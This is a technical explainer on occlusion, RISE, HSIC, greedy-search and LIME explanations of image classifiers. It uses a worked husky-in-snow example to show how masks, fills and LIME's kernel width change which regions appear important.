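# Occlusion and local surrogate explanations of image classifiers

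## Image classifiers and the question a region explanation answers

Occlusion and local surrogate explanations are two families of methods for finding out which parts of an image a classifier's output depends on. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "husky" or "school bus". Both families work by experiment: hide part of the image, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. Occlusion methods read the importance of the hidden part directly from that change. Local surrogate methods fit a simple model to many such changes and read importance from its weights. The best known of them is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*

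People want these explanations because a correct label can rest on unexpected evidence. Objects tend to appear in familiar settings, and a classifier trained on photos can learn the settings too. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on images from nine broad classes with the objects blacked out or covered. The classifiers still labeled about 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that classifiers trained on ordinary images needed the background to get the right answer for about 35% of test images.

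They also found that more accurate classifiers depend less on backgrounds, but the dependence has not gone away. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects from eight categories onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find the pairing of objects with backgrounds that hurt accuracy most, then tested it on the other half with new photos. Mean accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hard one. The effect varied widely by object and background. Among the classifiers used to pick the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 percentage points lower over buildings than over plain grey, while accuracy on dogs was no lower over snow than over grey. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports the same weakness in newer vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images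 paired with text and are now often used to classify images.

### Pixels, logits and probabilities

A classifier receives a colour photo as an array of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strengths of red, green and blue. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, becomes 150,528 numbers. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) use this size in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* and write a classifier as a function that takes an array of channels × height × width and returns C numbers, one for each class. C is usually 1,000 for classifiers trained on ImageNet, the labelled photo collection used in many experiments in this field.

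The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, its logit. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If z_c is the logit of class c, then

probability of class c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)].

The softmax probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. If a classifier with three classes returns logits of 4 for husky, 2 for wolf and 1 for cat, their probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

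The class score f is the number the classifier gives the class being explained. It is usually the probability, though some methods use the logit, and the choice can change the explanation. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A region that raises every logit by 5 therefore raises the husky logit without changing the husky probability. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods whose gradients shrink towards zero when a probability nears its limit. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also choose probabilities in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, arguing that they are bounded, easier to interpret and closer to what the classifier outputs.

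Each class probability depends on every logit, so when f is a probability, it can change because of evidence about a rival class. If hiding a region cut the wolf logit above from 2 to 0 and left the other two logits, including husky's, unchanged, the husky probability would rise from 0.84 to 0.94.

When a classifier assigns its predictions a probability of 0.90, it may be right more or less often than nine times in ten. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned did not match how often they were correct. This matters little for a region explanation, which accounts for the probability the classifier returned, whether or not that probability was accurate.

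### One photo and one class

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes local interpretability, which explains individual predictions, from global interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour across a dataset. The background studies of Xiao and colleagues and of Li are global in this sense. An occlusion map or a LIME explanation is local because it concerns one photo.

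Local and global findings can disagree and both be correct. Li's result for dogs over snow is an average over many photos, so the score for a particular husky photo could still depend heavily on snow. Li also counted an answer as correct if the classifier favoured dogs of any breed, so the result would not reveal a shift from husky to malamute. Conversely, one husky photo cannot establish that a classifier relies on snow in general. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse. To judge the whole model, they suggest looking at explanations for several images, chosen to cover different features with little repetition.

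The explanation of a single photo depends on which class is being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues used a photo to which a network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". They explained each class separately and got three different sets of regions. The fretboard supported "electric guitar", which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

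Elisha and colleagues observe that researchers have never agreed on what importance maps are for, and they distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from the broader "Why dog?" Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A map computed from the husky score alone answers "Why husky?" Comparing husky with shih-tzu requires replacing f with the difference between the two class scores.

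This is a narrow kind of explanation, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) call attribution in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. It divides a single prediction into contributions from the parts of the input. Other kinds of explanation include rules and comparisons with similar examples.

### Querying a classifier and reading its internals

Occlusion and LIME need only the class scores that the classifier returns for altered images. They therefore work on any kind of classifier, including one that a company offers through an online interface without releasing the network. Ribeiro and colleagues call such methods model-agnostic. The drawback is computation, because the classifier must run again for each altered image.

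Other methods use the network's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers its layers compute on the way to the logits, or its gradients. The gradient of the class score at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Occlusion and LIME are often compared with two of these methods. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses the grids of activations in a network's last convolutional layer, which record roughly where certain patterns occur in the image. It weights each grid by the gradient of the class's logit and adds the weighted grids into one coarse map. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up each pixel's gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photo. It then scales them so that the pixel scores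 sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images.

A gradient measures how a classifier's output responds to a very small change in the input, while hiding a region tests the effect of a larger change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that x does not matter, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Networks also have flat stretches, so changing a pixel slightly may have no effect even when removing the whole object would change the classification.

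A method that only queries networks gives the same explanation for any two that return the same output for every possible image, provided it uses the same altered images, even if the networks compute that output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, and it is one for finding out what the output depends on, but finding out how a network computes the output requires other tools.

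### Regions, masks and fills

A region is a connected set of pixels that the method hides or keeps as a unit when it alters an image. It may be a square or a superpixel, which an algorithm forms by grouping adjacent pixels of similar colour or texture. Superpixels can reduce an image from millions of pixels to hundreds or thousands of regions (Barcelos, Belém and colleagues, 2024, *A comprehensive review and new taxonomy on superpixel segmentation*).

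A mask records which regions of an image the method keeps and which it hides, usually as a 1 or a 0 for each. An image with n regions has 2^n possible masks, which is 8 for three regions and more than 10^15 for fifty. No one can run the classifier on every masked version of a photo with fifty superpixels, and much of the difference between methods is in which masks they try.

A classifier needs a number at every place in the image array, so hiding a region means replacing it with a fill, such as grey, the mean colour, a blur or generated content. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out superpixels, and Elisha and colleagues used black by default. The choice of fill affects the result, because a score that falls when grey covers the snow reflects both the loss of the snow and the addition of a grey patch. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want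 researchers to report those assumptions along with the map. Covert and colleagues sort 26 methods by three such choices: how a method removes part of the input, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each part's influence.

The result is usually an importance map, also called a saliency map, heat map or attribution map, which is an image that shows the importance score of each pixel or region. It can only show where the evidence lies. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The sepia tone is spread over the whole picture, so a list of present and absent superpixels cannot express it.

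### Faithfulness and human understanding

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires an explanation to pick out every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Human understanding is what people can correctly predict, detect or decide about the classifier after seeing explanations, and it neither guarantees faithfulness nor is guaranteed by it.

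For a photo of a husky in snow, an explanation map might highlight the snowy background. That map is faithful if the classifier's husky score depends on the snow, even if a viewer finds it surprising and suspects a fault in the method. A map that traces the dog looks right but may have almost nothing to do with the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones and computed the maps again. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, did not change. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using a classifier. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change.

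In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because anyone able to judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that better decisions don't prove faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions about when to trust the model, but the highlights would not show which words the model had used. Researchers therefore need to test claims about faithfulness on the classifier itself and claims about understanding in studies with people.

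### A husky photo with three regions

In an invented example, a classifier labels a photo "husky" with a class score of 0.90. The photo has three regions of equal area: face, body and snow. The table gives the husky score for each of the eight masks, with the same kind of fill in every hidden region.

| Regions kept | Mask (face, body, snow) | Class score f |
|---|---|---|
| Face, body and snow | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
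| Face and body | 1, 1, 0 | 0.70 |
| Face and snow | 1, 0, 1 | 0.85 |
| Body and snow | 0, 1, 1 | 0.80 |
| Face | 1, 0, 0 | 0.65 |
| Body | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 |
| Snow | 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 |

With no regions kept, the score is 0.10 rather than zero because the classifier still receives an image made entirely of fill, and softmax gives every class some share. Any score above 0.50 guarantees that "husky" is the predicted class. At 0.20, the prediction depends on the scores of the other classes, which the table omits. Snow raises the husky score whichever other regions are present. In the husky-and-wolf classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built for a study with people, snow was instead evidence for "wolf".

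The score is high only when the dog's face or body is visible, and it makes little difference which. With the snow in view, the score is 0.80 with the face hidden, 0.85 with the body hidden, and 0.20 with both hidden. With the snow hidden, it is 0.65 with only the face visible, 0.60 with only the body visible, and 0.10 with neither.

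## Occlusion: measuring what changes when a region is hidden

Occlusion hides one region at a time and records how far the class score f falls. If x is the whole image and x∖R is the same image with a fill in place of region R, then

occlusion effect of R = f(x) − f(x∖R).

A positive effect means that the class score falls when R is hidden, so R was supporting the class. A negative effect means that the score rises, which can happen when R contains evidence for a rival class. An effect of zero means that the score stays the same when R alone is hidden, which doesn't prove that the classifier ignores R. Much of the later work on occlusion is about this distinction.

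### The sliding grey square

The method goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* asked whether a network that labels a photo correctly has found the object or is relying on its surroundings. They covered part of a photo with a grey square and ran the network, then repeated this with the square at different positions all over the photo.

They drew two maps from the results. The first shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. Low values mark the important places. Subtracting each value from the score for the uncovered photo gives the occlusion effect at that position. The second map shows the most probable label for each position.

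One of their photos shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The second map shows that the network's top label became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was in view. The first map alone would have shown that the face mattered, but not which label replaced "Pomeranian".

Zeiler and Fergus also examined the feature map (the grid of responses to one learned pattern) that was most active in a late layer. In a photo of a car, this map responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photo, the most active map responded to people's faces, while the probability depended on a dog. The classifier combines many feature maps, so the most active one is a poor guide to what the output depends on. Occlusion avoids this problem by measuring how the output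 itself changes.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects, since the probability of the correct class fell sharply when a gray square covered the object. But they showed results for only three photos, which is weak evidence for a general claim, and later experiments by Xiao and colleagues showed how much classifiers can also rely on the background.

### What a full scan costs

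*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposes an alternative to occlusion and compares the two, using a 64-pixel occlusion window that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image. The window has (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions along each side, so a scan takes 21 × 21 = 441 queries, plus one for the unaltered image.

Such windows overlap, and a pixel near the centre lies under 64 of them. Li and colleagues give each pixel the average effect of all the windows that contain it. The averaging blurs the map, so with these settings a decisive detail a few pixels wide raises the scores across an area about 120 pixels wide.

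Moving the same window one pixel at a time would take 161 × 161 = 25,921 queries. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how authentic people judge images to be, used an even denser scan. It centred squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel and averaged the three drops in the predicted score. On a 224-pixel image, this would take 150,528 queries per network. Explaining one image for 60 versions of the networks took about two hours, which ruled the method out for one of the study's main comparisons.

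Using squares that do not overlap takes far fewer queries. An image of side L with squares of side w requires 1 + (L/w)² queries, as Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) note in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. A 224-pixel image with 32-pixel squares requires 50. The number still grows with the area of the image, and an image 8,192 pixels wide with 16-pixel squares requires 262,145.

### Why hiding one region at a time misses redundant evidence

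In the husky photo, hiding the snow lowers the class score from 0.90 to 0.70, an occlusion effect of 0.20. Hiding the face lowers the score by only 0.10, and hiding the body by only 0.05, so an importance map would show the snow brightest.

Hiding the dog's face and body together has an effect of 0.70, although their separate effects add up to only 0.15, because either part can make up for the loss of the other. The dog without the snow scores 0.70, and the snow alone scores 0.20, but the map could easily lead a reader to conclude that the classifier recognises huskies mainly by snow.

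Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) make the same point in *Making Sense of Dependence* with the example of a face, where covering one eye or the mouth may barely change the output, but covering both may change it a great deal. Occlusion misses this joint effect because, with n regions, it tries only n + 1 masks, one that hides nothing and n that each hide a single region. That is four of the husky's eight possible masks, and a tiny fraction of those for a photo with fifty superpixels.

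*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes occlusion as the first-order case, which measures regions one at a time. The second order measures pairs, and so on. Hiding every pair among fifty regions takes 1,225 queries, and hiding every group of three takes another 19,600. Even these queries would miss four regions that can each substitute for the others.

The opposite error is also possible. If a classifier needed both the face and the body, hiding either one would remove nearly the whole score, so their separate effects would add up to almost twice the drop from hiding both.

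The occlusion effects are still correct as a narrow measurement of how much the score changes when the fill replaces one region and the rest of the image stays the same. Hiding the snow does lower the score more than hiding any other single region. Occlusion involves no sampling, so a second scan with the same settings gives the same numbers. Apart from any influence of the fill, a large effect is good evidence that the output depends on the region. A small effect shows only that the classifier doesn't need the region when the rest of the image is visible.

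### RISE: hiding many regions at random

Petsiuk and colleagues' alternative, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE), hides many parts of the image at once. The importance of a pixel λ is the average class score over all random masks that keep it:

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ].

Here M is a random mask, and x ⊙ M is the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, so that hidden pixels become zero. RISE estimates this average from N random masks:

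S(λ) ≈ [1/(pN)] × Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) M_i(λ),

where p is the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel. In other words, the importance map is a sum of the masks, each weighted by the class score it produced.

Switching single pixels on and off at random would create a huge number of possible masks and could make the classifier's output change erratically. RISE therefore builds each mask from larger blocks:

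1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells. The mask now contains values between 0 and 1, and some pixels are merely dimmed.
3. Cut out a piece the size of the image, starting at a random offset of up to one cell in each direction. The cell borders then fall in different places from mask to mask.

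Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks to explain VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper network. In one photo of sheep, ResNet50 detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

The husky photo has only eight possible masks, so we can compute RISE's scores exactly. Four of the masks keep the face, with class scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.65, so the face gets their average, 0.775. The body gets 0.75 and the snow 0.6875, which moves the snow from first place to last. Half of the masks hide at least two of the three regions, and when that much is hidden, losing a remaining part of the dog lowers the class score a lot.

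The ranking depends on how much each mask hides. If the masks kept each region 90% of the time instead of half the time, most of them would hide one region or none, and RISE would return to occlusion's order:

| Region | Occlusion effect | RISE, regions kept 50% of the time | RISE, regions kept 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| Body | 0.05 | 0.750 | 0.870 |
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.6875 | 0.8795 |

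The two methods disagree because occlusion measures a region's importance when the rest of the photo is intact, while RISE measures it when about half of the photo is missing. RISE would give a fourth region with no influence a score of 0.60 in the middle column, the average over all masks, rather than zero, so only the differences between RISE scores are meaningful.

Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE did better than the sliding window on deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in order of importance. Li and colleagues found the same on insertion and suggest that RISE's more varied masks are the reason.

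Random masks introduce sampling noise. In the husky example, the face scores 0.025 higher than the body. With 100 random masks, the standard error of that difference is about 0.10, and RISE would rank the two in the wrong order about 40% of the time. With 4,000 masks, the standard error falls to 0.016 and the chance of a wrong order to about 6%. Real photos have many more regions to tell apart. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with noise scattered over the background, and say that this noise is a particular problem when objects vary in size.

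*GeoXplain* (2026) measured this noise in weather-forecasting models by computing each RISE map twice with independent sets of masks. The average correlation between the two maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered only nine cases, and the figures may not apply to photo classifiers, but the same check is easy to run on any classifier.

### Masks found by optimisation

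Instead of averaging over many masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one informative mask. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to destroy the class score while hiding as little as possible. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel, and the search minimises

λ × (total amount hidden) + f(image altered by m).

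The constant λ sets the penalty for hiding more of the image. In a second version, the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high.

Redundant evidence makes the two games give different answers. With a penalty of 0.3 for each hidden region of the husky image, hiding nothing gives a total of 0.90, hiding the snow gives 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00, and hiding the face and body gives 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, the lowest of all eight masks. The deletion game therefore selects the whole dog, which occlusion ranked below the snow. In the preservation game, with the same penalty for each region kept, the best mask keeps only the face. Either part of the dog is enough to preserve the prediction, so destroying it requires hiding both. Neither game shows that the body alone would have done almost as well as the face.

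A real mask has too many possible values to try them all, so Fong and Vedaldi use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the mask in the direction that lowers the total. They took 300 steps per photo. The method requires the classifier's gradients, so it does not work on a classifier that returns only scores, although they call it model-agnostic.

A search this free can also find masks that fool the network without removing the evidence. In one photo, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by searching for a coarse mask and enlarging it, and by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also shifted the mask slightly at random during the search so that it could not depend on exact pixel positions. They preferred to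 fill the hidden region with blur, because constant colours and noise create artefacts more easily.

Anyone can check the resulting masks by editing the photo. For a photo labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then hid each one by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They attributed this to ImageNet's chocolate sauce photos containing more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the photos they looked at. The method did less well on very small objects, because the penalties that keep masks smooth and compact favour objects that are easy to see.

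### HSIC: measuring dependence

Novello and colleagues returned to random masks but analysed the results differently. They divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, keep each patch with probability one half, and measure how strongly the class score depends on whether a patch is present. They use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a general statistic for dependence between two random quantities. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

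The calculation compares masks in pairs. Some pairs agree about a patch, because both masks keep it or both hide it, and other pairs disagree. If the class scores are closer together in agreeing pairs than in disagreeing ones, the score depends on the patch. For p masks the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (p − 1)²,

where the table K records which pairs of masks agree about the patch, L records how close their class scores are (1 for identical scores, falling towards 0 as they move apart), and H subtracts averages. When masks keep each patch half the time, this amounts to a quarter of the gap in average closeness between agreeing and disagreeing pairs. For the husky's face, the averages over all eight masks are 0.914 and 0.811, so HSIC is about 0.026. The body gets 0.019 and the snow 0.006, the same order as RISE gives at the same keeping rate.

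HSIC can detect some kinds of dependence that an average misses. If a region raised the score in half of its contexts and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, RISE would treat it like a region with no influence, whereas HSIC could detect its influence. But HSIC has no sign, so a region that counts against the class can look as important as one that supports it.

HSIC's main practical gain is speed. Novello and colleagues used 764 masks in their fast version and 1,536 in their more accurate one. The fast version explained a ResNet50 prediction in 0.96 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for RISE. HSIC did better on deletion and RISE on insertion, which Novello and colleagues attribute to HSIC's sharper maps and RISE's more spread-out ones.

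HSIC can also be used to measure redundancy and other interactions directly. Novello and colleagues compute the dependence on two patches together and subtract the dependence on each one separately. In a photo of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, compared with 8.2 for the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead. They chose this photo because it shows the effect well, and they say many images have no notable interactions.

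### Getting more from fewer queries

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 starts from greedy search, which builds a ranking one region at a time. It begins with every region hidden, reveals each one in turn and keeps the best, then repeats this with the remaining regions while the chosen ones stay visible. Because it retests regions after each choice, it can account for redundancy between them, but ranking fifty regions requires examining 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 combinations.

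The ranking also depends on the definition of "best". If the search uses only the score of the kept regions, the husky's face ranks first, the snow second and the body last, because the body adds little once the face is there. Many greedy methods also count how far the score falls when the chosen regions are removed from the full photo. The body then ranks second, because removing it along with the face lowers the score so much.

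Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this combined objective in *PhaseWin* and save queries by not retesting every region at every step. PhaseWin scans all the remaining regions, takes the best one, and sorts the others into promising, undecided and unpromising. It then retests only a small window of promising regions until their gains drop off, and starts another scan. On correctly classified ImageNet photos with fifty superpixels, PhaseWin needed about 870 to 950 queries, depending on the classifier, compared with about 1,740 for greedy search, 1,536 for HSIC and 5,000 for RISE. Its insertion score was 92 to 97% of greedy search's. An earlier version for object detection, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), reported over 95% of greedy search's quality with about a fifth of the computation.

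Both search methods beat RISE and HSIC by a wide margin on insertion and deletion, but that comparison favours the search methods. They choose regions by how the score changes as regions appear and disappear, which is nearly what the tests measure.

Greedy search can still miss a good combination, because it never undoes an early choice. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TRACE, a method that looks for the best set of exactly k regions. It samples many sets of that size, keeps the ones with the highest class scores, and makes their regions more likely to appear in the next round. For the husky with k = 2, the best set is the face and the snow, which scores 0.85, while keeping both parts of the dog scores only 0.70. The user has to choose k in advance, and the results vary somewhat from run to run.

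TRACE can also supply the starting point for a full greedy ranking. On ResNet-101 with 64 superpixels, this cut the number of queries from about 4,080 to 3,730 and raised the insertion score on correctly classified photos from 0.841 to 0.848. The small gain in score suggests that ordinary greedy search was already finding good combinations for this classifier.

For very large images, Danese and colleagues' Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR) saves queries by examining only the most influential regions in detail. It hides each of 16 large squares in turn, splits those with the largest effects into quarters, and repeats the process on the quarters. If it splits at most four squares at each level, it can reach 16-pixel squares in an image 8,192 pixels wide with at most 129 queries, compared with 262,145 for a full scan. On microscope slides of one to five and a half billion pixels, it used a median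 of 176 queries and located tumours better on average than the other perturbation methods tested.

The search depends on single-region effects, though, and Danese and colleagues warn that redundant evidence can make an important region look unimportant. If the search split only regions with more than half of the largest effect, it would divide the snow in the husky photo into smaller and smaller regions and leave the dog undivided. WaFR partly guards against this by reserving 127 of its queries for random masks, which hide many regions at once.

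## Local surrogates: how LIME fits a simple model around one image

LIME's local surrogate is an equation that gives each region a weight and predicts the class score for any mask. Comparing these predictions with the classifier's own scores shows how well the surrogate fits, a check that a map of occlusion effects does not allow.

### From a photo to a weighted regression

Ribeiro and colleagues give the classifier the pixels of an altered image, but they give the surrogate only the mask of ones and zeros used to produce that image.

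For a photo with d regions, the surrogate g is a linear equation:

g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_d z_d,

where z_j is the mask's entry for region j and w_j is the weight of that region. LIME chooses the surrogate that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the sampled masks, and f(z) is the class score of the image altered by mask z. The sample weight π(z) sets how much each altered image counts. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For linear surrogates, it is zero if at most K regions have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise, which makes K a hard limit on the number of regions in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 for their photo of the guitar and Labrador.

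The sample weight comes from an exponential kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the original and the altered image and σ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel concentrates the fit on images that closely resemble the original, and a wide kernel treats all the samples almost alike.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the photo into superpixels.
2. Draw N random masks. In the published version, LIME picks at random how many regions to draw, then draws that many from the photo.
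3. Run the classifier on the altered image for each mask.
4. Compute the sample weight of each altered image with the kernel.
5. Select K regions with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights.
6. Fit the weights of those K regions again by weighted least squares, without the Lasso penalty.

LIME uses Lasso to select regions because finding the best 10 out of 60 by comparing every set would mean fitting more than 75 billion regressions. It starts with a penalty strong enough to give every region a weight of zero, then relaxes the penalty until K regions have nonzero weights. The penalty also pulls the weights of the selected regions towards zero, so the last step refits them without it.

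Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of this design. The first is that masks cannot represent a property of the whole picture, such as sepia tone, their example. LIME would still return weights for a sepia photo. If hidden superpixels are filled with grey, the weights would probably follow superpixel area, since hiding a larger superpixel removes more of the tone. The second limit is that the surrogate is linear. If the class score depends on combinations of regions even for images close to the original photo, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the sampled images and showing the result to the user.

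### How the image code differs from the paper

For images, most settings in LIME's open-source Python package differ from those in the published algorithm. The table compares the paper's settings with the defaults in the package's documentation and code.

| Setting | Paper | Image code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000 and 15,000 in examples with text | 1,000 |
| Masks | Random number of regions drawn | Each region kept with probability one half |
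| Distance | Euclidean, between images | Cosine, between masks |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²), no fixed width | exp(−D²/2σ²), width 0.25 |
| Selection | K regions by Lasso | In effect none (limit of 100,000 regions) |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression |
| Fill | Grey | Mean colour of each superpixel |

Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, is the least important of these changes. With 1,000 samples and 60 superpixels, it shrinks the weights by only about 1%. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) leaves it out of the mathematical analysis because its effect is so small.

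The change in how the code draws masks has larger consequences. The published procedure varies how much it hides, so some samples stay close to the original photo. The code instead gives each superpixel an independent 50% chance of being hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui's ImageNet photos had about 60 superpixels on average, and for a photo with 60, about 95% of the code's masks hide between 22 and 38 of them. Fewer than one mask in 10,000 hides 15 or fewer. The code always includes the unaltered photo as one sample, but in a typical run no other sample looks much like the photo.

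Other libraries have their own defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the LIME code, sets the kernel width to 25 and the number of samples to 5,000. The cosine distance between two masks cannot exceed 1, so with that distance a width of 25 gives every sample a weight above 0.999 and the kernel has almost no effect. The Xplique library from DEEL-AI uses Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and 150 samples. Its documentation warns users to adapt the width to the size of their images, because otherwise the sample weights can all fall close to zero and the fit can fail. Two LIME explanations of the same photo may therefore come from quite different regressions.

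### How the kernel width can change the answer

The husky photo has only eight masks, so LIME can fit the surrogate to all of them, without sampling noise. The next table shows the weights under five kernels and R², the share of the variation in the class score that the surrogate accounts for.

| Sample weighting | Face | Body | Snow | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks equal | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.79 |
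| Each hidden region multiplies the sample weight by 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Default kernel of the image code | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Each hidden region multiplies the sample weight by 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Limit of an ever narrower kernel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The face ranks first and the snow last when all samples have equal weight, but the snow ranks first when each hidden region divides a sample's weight by ten. The last row repeats the occlusion effects from the previous section because an extremely narrow kernel leaves only the whole photo and the three masks that each hide one region to fit the model to.

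The shift comes from the redundancy between the face and the body. Hiding the face lowers the husky score by 0.10 when the body is visible, with or without the snow, but by 0.65 or 0.55, depending on the snow, when the body is hidden. With equal sample weights, these four drops average 0.35. A narrow kernel gives most of the weight to the case where the body and snow are both visible, and there the drop is only 0.10. The effect of the snow is 0.20 in three of its four cases and 0.10 in the other, so its weight hardly changes.

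If the user asks for K = 2 regions, Lasso with equal sample weights selects the face and the body, and the explanation shows a dog. With the factor of 0.1, it selects the snow and the face. Both explanations are correct for this classifier and photo, given their definitions of "local". The user cannot choose the kernel by R² either, because R² reaches 1.00 in the last row, where the surrogate fits four masks with four parameters.

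*Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the kernel width is hard to tune, particularly when there are many inputs, and that this makes LIME less reliable. The paper is about models in general, but photos with many superpixels show the problem clearly. With 60 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, hiding one more region in a half-hidden photo lowers the sample weight by only about 5%. Weighting the samples this way has nearly the same effect as using no kernel and keeping each region 51% of the time instead of 50%. In practice, default LIME measures how much a region matters when about half of the photo is missing, as RISE does.

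Narrowing the kernel fixes this only if the sampling also changes. At a width of 0.05, the 999 altered images of a photo with 60 superpixels have an expected combined sample weight of about 0.03, compared with 1 for the unaltered photo. This leaves the regression with almost no information to tell the regions apart. A user who wants an explanation close to the original photo needs to sample masks that hide only a few regions.

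### What LIME converges to

Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether LIME gives sensible explanations for classifiers simple enough to analyse by hand. They first proved that as the number of samples grows, the weights settle around fixed values, called the limit explanation. These values depend on the classifier, the photo, the superpixels, the fill and the kernel. Their guarantee is far too loose to help choose the number of samples, because the number it requires grows with d⁷ × exp(4/σ²), where d is the number of superpixels and σ is the kernel width. For 60 superpixels at the default width, that product exceeds 10⁴⁰.

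They also derived an exact formula for the limit explanation, which becomes simple when the kernel is very wide:

w_j = 2 × (average class score with region j kept − average class score over all masks).

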